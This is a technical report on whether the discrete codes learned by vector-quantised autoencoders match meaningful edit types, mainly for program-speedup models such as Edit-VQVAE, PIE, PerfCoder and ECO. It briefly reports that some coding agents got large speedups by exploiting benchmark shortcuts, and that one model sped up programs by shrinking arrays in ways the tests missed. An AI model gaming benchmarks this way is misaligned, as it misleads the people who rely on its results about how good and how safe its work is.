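# Discrete latent codes as controls for generative models: do the codes of vector-quantised autoencoders match meaningful edit types?

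## How a vector-quantised autoencoder turns a change into a code

A vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE) is a neural network that compresses data by choosing entries from a short list, which it learns during training. The list is the codebook, and each entry is a code. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced the design in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* and applied it to images, speech and video.

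Other researchers have since used the same kind of autoencoder to encode changes. They give the network an original and a changed version of it, such as a slow program and a faster one, or one video frame and the next, and train it to represent the change as a code. This report calls such a code an edit code. After training, a person can pick an edit code and have the network apply it to something new, or check which code the network assigned to a change to learn what kind of change it was.

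Both uses depend on what the codes mean. Edit types are kinds of change that people already have names for, such as "move left" or "replace a list with a heap". A programmer can use code 5 to make the second change if it puts in a heap wherever one would help. But if it does that in some programs and renames functions in others, choosing code 5 is little better than sampling a change at random.

### Autoencoders and posterior collapse

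An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input x, such as a picture, into a latent vector z, a much shorter list of numbers. The decoder rebuilds an approximation of x from z. Because z is too small to hold everything in x, the encoder learns to keep the information that is most useful for rebuilding x.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds probability. Its encoder outputs a distribution q(z|x) over latent vectors, usually a Gaussian with a centre and a width, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. Training maximises

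$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second part subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q(z|x) lies from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior. An encoder that ignores x can reduce this penalty to zero by matching the prior exactly, but passing on information about x makes the penalty positive.

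A VAE can sometimes do better on its training objective by leaving the latent vector z unused. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) describes a VAE trained on sentences, with a decoder that predicted each word from the words before it. Such a decoder can do well without z, and in almost every run of the plain version the KL term fell to zero, which means z carried no information about the sentence. This failure is called posterior collapse. With two fixes the KL term rose to 2, and it rose to 15 when Bowman and colleagues also hid the earlier words from the decoder, which then had to rely more on z.

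Collapse can also be partial. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, describe models in which some dimensions of z barely vary while others stay active. They found that a class label can still be read from a dimension that barely varies. The usual statistics miss this because they measure how much a dimension varies, not what information the variation carries. Similarly, a model can use a discrete code constantly even if the code matches nothing a person would recognise.

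### The lookup and the three losses

A VQ-VAE replaces the random draw with a lookup. Its codebook holds K vectors, e₁ to e_K, in the same space as the encoder's output. For an input x the encoder produces a vector z_e(x), and the network finds the nearest code:

$$k = \arg\min_j \|z_e(x) - e_j\|.$$

The decoder then receives e_k in place of z_e(x). For an image, the network repeats the lookup at every cell of a grid (32 by 32 in one of the 2017 experiments), using the same codebook for every cell.

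The lookup makes the encoder hard to train. A network learns from gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. A small change in z_e(x) almost never alters which code is nearest, so the true gradient through the lookup is zero nearly everywhere and the encoder would learn nothing. Van den Oord and colleagues get round this with the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input, unaltered, to the encoder's output. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* that, for a smooth loss, the squared error of this approximation shrinks at least in proportion to the squared distance between z_e(x) and the chosen code. The estimator therefore works best when the codes are close to the encoder's outputs.

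The full loss has three terms:

$$L = -\log p(x|e_k) + \|\mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e_k]\|^2.$$

The 2017 paper prints the first term without its minus sign, but training minimises L, so the sign belongs there. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats what is inside the brackets as a constant. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. The second is the codebook loss, which pulls the chosen code towards the encoder's output. The third is the commitment loss, which pulls the encoder's output towards the chosen code and stops it from moving faster than the codes can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set the weight β to 0.25 and report that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference.

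If a codebook has three codes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.3), the squared distance to code 1 is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. For code 2 it is 0.8² + 0.7² = 1.13, and for code 3 it is 1.8² + 1.3² = 4.93. Code 1 is nearest, so the decoder receives (1, 0). The codebook loss is 0.13 and the commitment loss is 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.0325, so together they add 0.1625 to the reconstruction loss. With a step size of 0.1, the codebook loss moves code 1 from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.06), nearer the encoder's output, and leaves codes 2 and 3 unchanged.

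Suppose the reconstruction was poor, and the gradient at the decoder's input is (3, −3). The straight-through estimator copies that gradient to the encoder. If we ignore the small pull of the commitment loss and treat the encoder's output as if training could move it directly, a step of 0.1 moves it from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.6). That point is closer to code 2, so the network will assign this input a different code the next time it processes it. This is how an input changes category during training.

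If each input stays assigned to the same code, the best position for a code is the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. K-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters, uses the same rule. A code is therefore the centre of a cluster, and its meaning depends on which inputs the encoder places close together.

### Codes for content and codes for changes

In the 2017 experiments, each code represented content, either a patch of an image or a short stretch of sound, and the decoder rebuilt x mainly from these codes. For an edit code, the encoder receives both an original x and a changed version y. The decoder receives x and the code and rebuilds y, so the reconstruction loss becomes −log p(y | x, e_k).

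*Learning to Represent Edits* (Yin, Neubig and colleagues, 2018) explains the reasoning for this arrangement, though it uses a continuous vector of 512 numbers instead of a codebook. The encoder could ignore x and pack y into the latent vector. To prevent this, the paper limits what the vector can hold and gives the decoder full access to x. The model can then rebuild y most efficiently by copying as much as possible from x and using the vector only for the difference. The two best-known systems in this report take the same approach with discrete codes. *Learning to Improve Code Efficiency* (Chen, Tarlow and colleagues, 2022) uses 64 codes for program edits, and *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses 8 for video games.

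Giving the decoder x lets it predict y without the code, much like the earlier words in the sentence model. If y is nearly the same as x, a decoder that copies x and ignores the code already scores well. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (Dang, Tran and Nguyen, 2023) proves for a simplified, linear model that correlation between input and output is one cause of posterior collapse when the decoder also receives the input. An edited program correlates very strongly with its original, as does a video frame with the one before it.

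The VQ-VAE has some protection against posterior collapse. Its encoder puts all its probability on one code, and the prior during training gives every code probability 1/K, so the KL term always equals log K. Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2019) argue in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* that this makes the model naturally resistant to collapse, because the network can't reduce the KL term by sending less information. That reasoning is sound, but a constant KL term doesn't guarantee that the code carries information, since a network that assigned code 1 to every input would also have a KL term of log K.

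Forcing information through the latent variable does not make that information useful either. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) considers a predictor that receives both the source and a latent variable. It rejects a common remedy for collapse, which reserves a minimum amount of information for each latent dimension, arguing that requiring more information than the predictor can use adds noise instead of structure. This argument is not tested experimentally, but it applies to edit codes too.

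### How much one code can carry

A choice among K codes carries at most log₂ K bits, so 8 codes allow 3 bits and 64 codes allow 6. Van den Oord and colleagues compressed whole frames from a 3D game environment into three codes, each from a codebook of 512, or 3 × 9 = 27 bits per frame. The rebuilt frames still kept the layout of the room and the nearby walls, while the decoder generated fine texture that the codes did not specify.

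A code carries less information on average when the network uses some codes more than others. Suppose a codebook has eight codes but the network uses only four, for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of its inputs. The entropy, or average information per choice, is then 1.75 bits, compared with 3 bits if it used all eight equally. Researchers often report this as perplexity, which *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) describes as the effective number of active codes. In this example, the perplexity is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4.

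In bad cases most of the codebook goes unused, a failure called codebook collapse. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, trace it to drift in the encoder. Each training step updates only the chosen codes, but a change to the encoder's weights shifts its outputs for every input. A code that was nearest to some of those outputs can stop being nearest to any. It then gets no more updates, and the outputs drift further from it. In their tests on photographs of faces, with 64-dimensional codes, one standard method used 66% of the codes in a codebook of 64 but 3% in a codebook of 1,024.

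Engineers can now largely fix this. One remedy resets idle codes to an average of recent encoder outputs, and *NSVQ* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept all 65,536 codes of an image model in use. But full use is a poor guide to quality. In the face experiments, a method that used all 64 codes produced far worse reconstructions than the method that left a third of them idle, and Fang and colleagues prove more generally that a fully used codebook can still be a poor one.

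K is kept small in the hope that each code will represent a general category of change. With a million before-and-after pairs and 64 codes, each code covers more than 15,000 pairs on average. A code can't store that many different outputs, so it can lower the loss only by giving the decoder information that helps across many of those pairs. "Use a heap here" is a plausible example. A short list of codes is also easier for a person to try out, which is one reason Bruce and colleagues give for using only eight.

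### Speech codes and phonemes

The first evidence that such categories can resemble human ones came from speech. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on recordings, without text or other labels for what people were saying. It had 128 possible codes and used 25 per second of sound. They then matched each code to the phoneme (a basic speech sound of a language) that most often occurred with it, out of 41. The matches were right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for always guessing the most common phoneme.

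That is a strong result for a network that had never seen a phoneme label, but the phoneme assigned to a code is still wrong half the time. The score also tests the match only from codes to phonemes. Several codes can share a phoneme without lowering the score, so it doesn't show that each phoneme has its own code. Van den Oord and colleagues add in a footnote that a code's meaning could depend on the codes before it. If so, a table that assigns one phoneme to each code would understate the information the codes carry.

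To make the codes follow phonemes more closely, Chorowski and colleagues first penalised rapid change between neighbouring latent vectors, but the model settled on a constant output. They then randomly replaced latent vectors with one of their neighbours, with probability 0.12, so that each vector had to be useful slightly before and after its own moment. This was crucial for good results on a speech benchmark at higher code rates. The codes therefore resemble phonemes partly because the researchers built in their knowledge that speech sounds last longer than a single frame.

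Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, tested in both directions how well codes match phonemes in Mimi, a speech compressor with eight codebooks. The first codebook has 2,048 codes and was trained partly to imitate another speech model. On average, a code in that codebook coincided with its most common phoneme 89% of the time. But a phoneme's most common code accounted for only 39% of the phoneme's occurrences, and each phoneme was spread over about six codes. The codes also varied with context. For some sounds, including "s", the two test sentences used almost entirely different codes. All the speakers read the same two sentences, so a code tied to one particular word would look the same as a code tied to a phoneme, and the 89% probably overstates how closely codes match phonemes.

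Saloev and colleagues also intervened on the codes, using eight other sentences from one speaker. They replaced a single code from the first codebook, rebuilt the audio and ran it through a speech recogniser. The recogniser's word error rate was 49.3%, the same as with no replacement. When they replaced every code from that codebook, it rose to 70.1%. A code can therefore be a good sign of a phoneme and still have no measurable effect when changed alone. In this case, the other seven codebooks made up for the loss.

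### What the loss leaves out

No term in the loss rewards the codes for matching categories a person would choose. The reconstruction term rewards whatever reduces error most, and in video a lighting change across the whole frame can contribute more to the total error than a small character stepping left. The other two terms only keep codes and encoder outputs close together.

Another weakness of edit codes is that the training loss doesn't require them to keep one meaning across inputs. A network could use code 1 for "left" and code 2 for "jump" in most games, but swap the two meanings in games with a blue background. The encoder and decoder both receive the original frame, so the encoder can apply the swap and the decoder can undo it. The reconstructions and the loss would be unchanged, but a player who presses 1 would step left in some games and jump in others. If real codes keep one meaning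 across inputs, it is because networks tend to learn simple rules more easily than complicated ones.

Yin and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in their continuous edit vectors. They ran automatic tools that make known types of edit to C# programs, and plotted the resulting vectors. Simple and distinctive edits, such as shortening `i = i + 1` to `i++`, formed tight clusters. But the vectors for removing a redundant type cast were in the same region as those for removing an explicit argument list. A programmer would call these different edits, but both delete names wrapped in parentheses, and Yin and colleagues concluded that the vectors depended heavily on surface tokens.

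Plots like these are common evidence in this field. They project vectors with many dimensions onto two or three, most simply by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average from all the vectors, then finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. A two-dimensional plot shows each vector's position along the first two directions and discards the rest. If those two directions account for 30% of the total variance, the plot leaves out the other 70%, and groups that overlap in it may be far apart in the full space. Clean separation between groups shows that the vectors differ in some way, but not that the difference corresponds to an edit type or that choosing a code will produce it.

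So a plot can't settle the matter alone, and neither can a good reconstruction score or a fully used codebook. Four questions apply to each of the systems that follow:

1. Is the code consistent? It should produce the same kind of change on different inputs, including inputs unlike the ones that suggested its name.
2. Is it distinct from the other codes? Six codes that all do the same thing are one category with six numbers.
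3. Can people name it? Several people who look at its effects separately should arrive at roughly the same description.
4. Does it work as a control? The direct test is a code swap, which keeps the input fixed, changes only the code and compares the outputs.

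## Sixty-four codes for making programs faster

A programmer can often speed up a slow program in several ways, such as switching to a better data structure, stopping a loop early or replacing their own function with a built-in one. Chen and colleagues thought a network could learn categories like these from examples and offer them to programmers as hints. Their model, the Edit-VQVAE, has a codebook of 64 codes, and they wanted each code to stand for one kind of improvement.

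### Pairs of slow and fast programs

The examples came from Google Code Jam, a competition in which tens of thousands of people submitted answers to about 180 problems. Chen and colleagues kept the correct Python solutions and used each one's running time on the largest test for its problem. Some finished in a fraction of a second, while others reached the five-second limit. Fast solutions were rare, and running time differed twofold between the median solution and the 90th percentile.

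They then replaced the names in each program with generic tokens. In their printed examples, every variable becomes `v`, every function the contestant defined becomes `f` and every piece of text becomes `STRING`. A line such as `total = price * count` would become `v = v * v`. This removes differences that have no effect on speed, but the programs no longer work, because nothing shows which `v` is which. Anyone using the model's output has to put the names back.

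Chen and colleagues measured how similar the renamed programs were using ROUGE-8, a score based on how many runs of eight consecutive tokens two texts share. They paired similar programs when one was at least 1.2 times faster than the other. This gave 806,041 pairs for training and 1,458 for validation, and they set aside 100 slow programs as test inputs.

This procedure can pair programs written by different people, so an "edit" in this dataset may include differences in style as well as whatever made one program faster. The model has no way to distinguish the stylistic differences from those that affect speed.

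### Subtracting one program from another

The encoder is a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, though a small one with six layers and vectors of 128 numbers. It reads a program and condenses it into a single vector. The same encoder processes the slow program x and the fast program y, and the model subtracts one result from the other:

$$z_{\text{edit}} = z_{\text{fast}} - z_{\text{slow}}.$$

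It then finds the code nearest to this difference. The decoder receives the slow program, with the chosen code's vector added to the representation of its tokens, and learns to produce the fast program. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix computes the "fast" vector from the slow program, but the main text has it the right way round.)

Subtraction might help because it cancels what the slow and fast programs have in common, including most of what is specific to the problem they solve. Suppose the encoder places one slow program at (2, 1) and its faster version at (2, 4). It places a slow program for a different problem at (7, 5) and its faster version at (7.2, 7.9). The two slow programs are far apart, but the differences within the pairs are (0, 3) and (0.2, 2.9), so both pairs would probably get the same code. For this to work, the encoder must learn to arrange programs so that similar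 edits move them in similar directions. The training loss encourages this only indirectly.

Each pair of programs gets only one code. Chen and colleagues hoped that a code would represent a single conceptual or localised change, but if the two programs differ in three ways, one code has to cover all three. Each code also covers about 12,600 training pairs on average, so the decoder has to infer the details of each edit from the slow program.

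After training, a user needs only the decoder, which takes a program and a number from 1 to 64 and returns a rewritten program. In one of the paper's examples, the rewritten program uses a heap, a structure that gives quick access to the smallest item in a collection, and the programmer would then work that idea into the original. The codes have no names, so a new user would have to try them one by one or read all 64 outputs. Chen and colleagues did not test whether programmers find the hints useful.

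### Scores that compare text

Since the renamed programs can't run, Chen and colleagues judged each output by comparing it with contestants' real solutions. For a test program x, the set of reference programs R(x) contains solutions to the same problem that ran faster than x and resemble it. (The printed formula keeps programs whose ROUGE-8 similarity to x is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues describe the threshold as marking out a neighbourhood around x, so the inequality is probably the wrong way round.)

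For a generated program ŷ, the "correctness" score is

$$S_C = \mathrm{BLEU}\big(\hat{y},\, R(x)\big).$$

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, scores a text from 0 to 1 by how many of its short token sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. It doesn't measure whether a program is correct, so a program with a single wrong comparison sign could score close to 1 and still fail every test.

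There are two efficiency scores. The hard one requires an exact match with a reference program:

$$S_{EH} = \max_{y \in R(x)} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} = y]\;\frac{\min_{y' \in R(x)} \mathrm{runtime}(y')}{\mathrm{runtime}(y)}.$$

If the references take 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, an output identical to the first scores 1, one identical to the second scores 0.5, and one that differs from all three by a single token scores 0. The soft score is a version of BLEU that gives faster references more weight (here 1, 0.5 and 0.25). Neither score measures speedup, because neither takes the running time of x into account.

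The diversity score measures how well the whole set of outputs Ŷ(x) covers the references:

$$S_D = \frac{1}{|R(x)|}\sum_{y \in R(x)} \max_{\hat{y} \in \hat{Y}(x)} \mathrm{BLEU}(\hat{y}, y).$$

For each input, the Edit-VQVAE generated one program per code, and the baseline models generated 64 random samples. The main baseline was a plain Transformer trained on the same pairs. A second Transformer was trained only on the pair with the largest speedup for each slow program. The table gives the average and best scores over the 64 outputs.

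| Model | Correctness, average | Correctness, best | Exact-match efficiency, average | Exact-match efficiency, best | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-VQVAE | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.059 | 0.359 | 0.807 |
| Plain Transformer | 0.572 | 0.733 | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.655 |
| Transformer, largest speedups only | 0.575 | 0.769 | 0.015 | 0.242 | 0.684 |

The Edit-VQVAE does best on every measure. Chen and colleagues attribute this to each slow program having many good answers. A plain Transformer has to spread its predictions over all of them, and a random sample from that mixture may not be a good version of any. A code lets the decoder focus on one answer. The lead in correctness is smaller for the best output (0.134) than for the average one (0.188), which fits this explanation because bad samples don't lower the score when only the best output counts.

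The soft efficiency score adds little because it is within 0.04 of correctness for all of these models. The exact matches are more informative because they are the only outputs with a known running time. Each test program can contribute at most 1 to the score, so a best score of 0.359 means that at least 36 of the 100 test programs had a match among their 64 outputs, compared with at least 13 for the plain Transformer. That is a real advantage, but a user would still have to find the matching program among the 64 without being able to run any of them.

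The model may also have memorised some of those matches. Chen and colleagues split the data by program pair, not by problem. There were about 180 problems and 800,000 pairs, so the model had almost certainly trained on other solutions to the test problems. It could even have learned to produce the matching reference from a different starting program. Renaming makes this easier, because two solutions that differ only in their names become the same text.

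All of these scores also treat the 64 outputs as an unordered set, which is a more important limit for judging whether the codes are edit types. If code 5 introduced a heap in one program and code 20 did so in the next, no number in the table would change. The scores show that the codes together lead to useful alternatives, but they can't show that any one code makes the same kind of edit in different programs.

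### Removing the subtraction or the codebook

Chen and colleagues also trained two altered versions of the model. The first kept the codebook but dropped the subtraction. Its encoder received the slow and fast programs joined together, and training did not converge. They suggest that the scale of a Transformer encoder's output is hard to control without the subtraction.

This is good evidence that the subtraction helped in training the model. It is weaker evidence that only subtraction would have helped, because the altered version also had four times as many parameters. We also can't tell whether subtraction makes the codes more meaningful, because there was no working model without it to compare.

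The second version, the Edit-VAE, kept the subtraction but replaced the codebook with the continuous Gaussian latent vector of an ordinary VAE. It suffered posterior collapse and could produce only one program for each input. Chen and colleagues do not mention trying fixes like those Bowman and colleagues used on their sentence model. The result shows that a codebook avoids the problem, but a continuous vector might avoid it too with such fixes.

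The collapsed model's single output, though, scored 0.785 for correctness, higher than both the Edit-VQVAE's average of 0.760 and the best of 64 samples from either Transformer. A model can therefore do very well on this measure without using edit information, probably because the references resemble the slow program by design, so an output that changes little will resemble them too. On exact-match efficiency, the collapsed model scored only 0.027. The codes allow 64 different attempts, a few of which match known faster programs.

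### Measuring real speed with PIE

*Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced PIE, a dataset of C++ solutions to competition problems. It pairs an earlier version of a programmer's solution with a later version by the same programmer when the running time fell by more than 10%. The training set has 77,967 pairs from 1,474 problems, and the test set has 978 pairs from 41 other problems.

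Shypula and colleagues measured running time in gem5, a processor simulator, because real machines gave unreliable results. When they timed 500 pairs of identical programs on ordinary hardware, the second program appeared to be 1.12 times faster on average, and 1.91 times faster in the top 5% of pairs. The Code Jam data counted a speedup of 1.2 times as an improvement, so some of the Edit-VQVAE's training pairs may contain no real improvement. How many depends on how carefully the competition timed its entries.

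Because their programs could be run, Shypula and colleagues could test correctness and speed directly. Their best model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on PIE and synthetic examples. The fastest correct program from eight attempts was on average 6.86 times as fast as the original, compared with 3.66 times for the programmers' own improvements. With a single attempt, the average speedup was 3.02 times, and about 62% of the programs were correct. No such figures exist for the Edit-VQVAE.

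They also tried a discrete control. During training they labelled each fast program from 1 to 10 according to how close it came to the best known solution, and at test time they asked for a 10. This raised the best-of-eight speedup of one open model, Code Llama 13B, from 2.71 to 5.65, while the share of test programs with a correct result fell from 75% to 71%. The user again picks from a short list, but knows what each entry means because the researchers defined it. However, the label specifies only how fast the program should be, not what kind of edit to make.

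To see which edits their best model made, Shypula and colleagues sorted 120 of its outputs by hand. About 34% of the changes were to the algorithm, 26% to input and output, and 21% to data structures, and 19% were miscellaneous. In 10 of the 120 cases, the program was faster only because the model had shrunk an array, which may not be safe on inputs that the tests didn't cover. A programmer would recognise these categories, but they are very broad. "Algorithm" includes both redesigning a recursive method and deleting a redundant check. The researchers also applied the categories after the model had made its edits, and the model never had to choose between them.

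### Edit types written in words

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) made named edit types part of the model's training in *PerfCoder*. They gave a language model the slow and fast programs from PIE and asked it to list the strategies that separated them. The model produced 60,650 differently worded names. The researchers read 1,000 of these, drew up fifteen categories such as "Data Structure Selection" and "Loop Efficiency Techniques", and had a model sort the rest. About 90% of the strategies fitted a category.

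So words need grouping too, because a language model can describe the same edit in hundreds of ways. In a VQ-VAE, the codebook groups by distance between vectors. *EditLord* (Li, Jan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model instead. The model wrote rules for each pair of programs, merged rules that meant the same thing and deleted any that were too vague or too specific. For example, it could merge "switch from cin to scanf" with "switch from std::cin to scanf", two wordings of a change to a faster way of reading input. Grouping by vector distance might also match these two, but the language model can merge rules that share a purpose even when they have hardly any words in common.

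In Yang and colleagues' version of the PIE data, about 87% of pairs involved faster input or output and more than 75% involved more efficient loops, so at least 61% involved both. The Edit-VQVAE uses one code per pair, so if the Code Jam pairs are similar, most of the 64 codes had to represent combinations of edits. A description in words can list each edit separately. *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* (2025), for example, prompts a language model to break the difference between two programs into a sequence of edits and explain why each might help.

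Yang and colleagues trained the same model with and without named edit strategies to test whether naming the edits produces faster programs. The average speedup was 2.50 with the strategies and 2.11 without. But the share of programs that became at least 10% faster hardly changed (33.1% against 32.6%), and the share of correct programs fell from 63% to 43%. Naming a strategy seems to have led the model to make bigger changes, which gave larger speedups when they worked but broke the program more often.

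The strategies helped a stronger model much more. GPT-5 alone achieved a speedup of 1.96 on PIE, and 4.82 when it followed strategies from a small PerfCoder model. The small model had received extra training that rewarded strategies leading to fast programs, so the quality of the advice mattered as well as its being in words. When Yang and colleagues asked another model, Qwen2.5, to write and follow its own strategies, its speedup fell from 1.50 to 1.32.

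People can also correct rules that are written in words. In a test of EditLord, two of its authors removed bad rules, added useful ones and revised the descriptions of what each program should do. The share of programs that a small model got right on the first attempt rose from 28.9% to 53.0%, although the average speedup rose only from 1.7 to 1.9. Other users might improve the results less, because they would not know the method as well. If none of the Edit-VQVAE's 64 codes makes the right edit, a user cannot correct them this way, because they are not written in words.

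### Google's dictionary of anti-patterns

The largest practical use of named edit types is at Google. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *ECO*, describe a system that searches the company's software for known inefficiencies and fixes them. Three of its authors, including Maas, had also worked on the Edit-VQVAE. (An unrelated system by Kim (2025), also called *ECO*, turns pairs of slow and fast programs into written advice for language models.)

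Google's system starts from a dictionary of anti-patterns, which are common but wasteful ways of writing code. Lin and colleagues built it by searching past changes to Google's software for signs of a speed improvement. The dictionary draws on about 55,000 changes and has around 40 categories, such as "unnecessary copies" and "redundant map operations". People recognise these edit types because human experts chose the categories.

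The system then looks for similar functions among those that use the most computing time, and a language model rewrites them. Each rewrite has to pass automated tests and reviews by both the language model and the engineers responsible for that software. Google has put more than 6,400 sets of changes into use and had to reverse fewer than 0.5% of them. The changes have saved the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores.

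Edits of the same type can look very different in code, as one of the categories shows. In C++, a vector is a list that can grow, and when it runs out of room the program has to move its contents to a larger block of memory. Reserving enough room at the start avoids this. Lin and colleagues collected six forms of the problem, some of which have no visible loop or no ordinary vector. Clang-Tidy, a widely used tool that relies on fixed rules, could reliably fix one of the six, while ECO fixed all of them. Any system that groups edits by surface text would have trouble putting these in one category.

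ECO uses learned vectors to help find places for an edit, but not to define the edit types. It represents each function as a vector and searches for functions whose vectors are closest to those of past examples of an anti-pattern. In a test on 1,803 functions, vectors from a network trained on programs scored 0.19 out of 1 for ranking the right functions near the top, compared with 0.03 for simple word counts.

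A category that is easy to name can still work badly as a control. Lin and colleagues tracked the changes that ECO proposed in three categories. About 57% of the vector changes went into use and stayed there, as did 47% of those that removed unnecessary copies, but only 15% of those that targeted redundant map operations, where a program looks up the same entry more than once. Of the map changes, 37% failed tests and human reviewers rejected 47%. C++ programmers would easily recognise this edit type, but the model often made mistakes with it, such as adding an entry at the wrong moment.

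### Coding agents and the missing comparison

By 2026, much of this work had moved to agents, which are language models that can run programs, measure them and try again. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) compares 16 of them on 32 optimisation tasks. Each agent produced a correct program on at least 26 tasks. The two agents based on Anthropic's Claude at least doubled the program's speed on 22 or more tasks, and the others did so on 8 to 17.

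An agent like this can find the slow part of a program, change it and check whether the change helped, without having to choose from a list of edit types. The check seems valuable. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent's success rate on 81 performance bugs rose from 3% to 20% when it had to time its own fixes. The Edit-VQVAE had no such check because its programs couldn't run. Timing can mislead, though, and *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) reports that some large speedups came from exploiting shortcuts in the benchmark. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes a stricter standard, in which an agent's change must be correct and its speedup is divided by the one a human expert achieved.

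Named edit types are still useful for understanding what agents do. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites a study that sorted agents' proposed speed improvements into 52 topics and found that some kinds were more likely to be accepted than others. But the study categorised the edits after they were made, as with the hand-sorted edits from PIE.

Words have largely replaced the learned codes that Chen and colleagues used to make programs faster. This doesn't prove that the codes were a bad idea, because the Edit-VQVAE was a small network trained from scratch on programs without names, while its successors started from large language models already trained on a great deal of software. The experiments on PIE, PerfCoder and EditLord did not test a learned codebook, so they don't show how well one would work with such a model. Words also suit program edits unusually well, because programmers already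 had names for many of these edits.

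## What the program-edit codes mean, and what the plots show

The scores for the Edit-VQVAE do not show whether any one code makes the same kind of edit in different programs. Chen and colleagues address this with a general description of the codes, six sample edits and two plots.

They write that each code is often responsible for "a single syntactic change", such as adding a heap, adding functions, or converting between for-loops and while-loops. A programmer would recognise these as edit types. But the paper's introduction makes a narrower claim, that a code may control the data structure "for a particular problem". They don't say whether a code adds a heap only to solutions of one contest problem or wherever a heap would help, which would be much more useful.

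### Six sample edits

The samples show three test programs, each with two edits that the model generated. In the first program, the model makes a loop stop early. In the second, it replaces a list comprehension with Python's `map` function, so `[int(v) for v in input().split()]` becomes `map(int, input().split())`. In the third, one edit rewrites a loop condition. The other writes integer division differently and adds the `import math` line that the new version needs.

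These edits are easy to name, which is a good sign for a small network that learned from programs where every variable is called `v`. It is less clear that they all save time. Taking `math.floor` of an ordinary division is usually slower than using Python's integer division operator, `//`, and a while-loop that updates its own counter is usually slower than a for-loop. Some codes may reflect differences in style between contestants. Such a code could still be a good edit type, but it would be a poor hint for someone who wants a faster program.

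The early-exit edit also came with other changes. Chen and colleagues point out that these don't affect what the program does and that a programmer can ignore them, which is fair if the output is only a hint. But the code still made more than one change to this program, and a single example can't show which of those changes it would make again in another program.

A bigger problem is that each sample shows two edits of the same program. This is evidence that the model can produce different edits, but testing consistency requires applying one code to several programs. The labels "Edit #1" and "Edit #2" could be code numbers, but the paper doesn't say so. If they are, the samples are evidence against consistency, because Edit #2 brings in the `math` module in one program and does nothing similar in the other two.

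We also don't know how Chen and colleagues chose the samples. With 100 test programs and 64 codes, the model can generate 6,400 outputs. Even if only one in a hundred were a clean edit that a person could name, they would have 64 good examples to choose from.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 64 codes are consistent, so "often" could mean fifty codes or fifteen. No one labelled the edits without knowing which code had produced them, so we also don't know how well different people's labels would agree. The samples make it plausible that some codes match edit types, but they don't support a stronger claim.

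### Slow programs that move together

The first plot covers codes 8, 20 and 40. For each code, Chen and colleagues took program pairs that the network had assigned to it and used PCA to plot their vectors in three dimensions. Blue dots are slow programs and green dots are their faster versions. The green dots lie in a different region from the blue ones, and within each code the programs tend to move together. Chen and colleagues had expected the slow programs to all move to a faster region if a code stands for a similar edit each time, and they saw this in the plot.

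However, we would expect much the same picture if the edits had nothing in common. The network assigns a pair to code k because the difference between its two vectors is closer to e_k than to any other code. If r is whatever remains of the difference after subtracting e_k, then

$$z_{\text{fast}} = z_{\text{slow}} + e_k + r.$$

Training pushes r to be small. Every pair assigned to code 8 therefore moves by roughly e₈, whatever the programmers changed.

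PCA keeps this pattern because it is linear. If W is the matrix that projects a vector onto the three plotted directions, then

$$W z_{\text{fast}} - W z_{\text{slow}} = W e_k + W r.$$

PCA subtracts the same average from every vector, so the average cancels out of each movement. Movements that are nearly parallel in the full space stay nearly parallel in the plot, unless e_k points mostly along directions that the plot leaves out.

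Suppose code 1 is at (3, 0) and the next nearest code is at (0, 3). Three pairs of programs might look like this:

| Edit | Slow program | Fast program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a list with a heap | (0, 0) | (2.9, 0.2) | (2.9, 0.2) |
| Move repeated lines into a function | (1, 4) | (4.1, 3.9) | (3.1, −0.1) |
| Read the input with `map` | (5, 2) | (8.0, 2.1) | (3.0, 0.1) |

All three differences are within 0.25 of code 1 and about four units from the other code, so the network gives each pair code 1. On a plot, the differences are three arrows of about the same length pointing right. A programmer would call these edits unrelated. An encoder could easily place unrelated edits together. For example, among the C# edits of Yin and colleagues, removing a type cast landed near removing an argument list.

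The shared movement in the plot suggests that these three codes fit their pairs fairly well. Even the nearest code can be far from a pair's difference, and if r were often larger than e_k, the arrows would point in all directions. This is evidence of how tightly the differences cluster, but it doesn't show what the edits in a cluster have in common. The plot also covers only three of the 64 codes and three of the 128 directions, and the paper doesn't report how much of the variance those directions contain.

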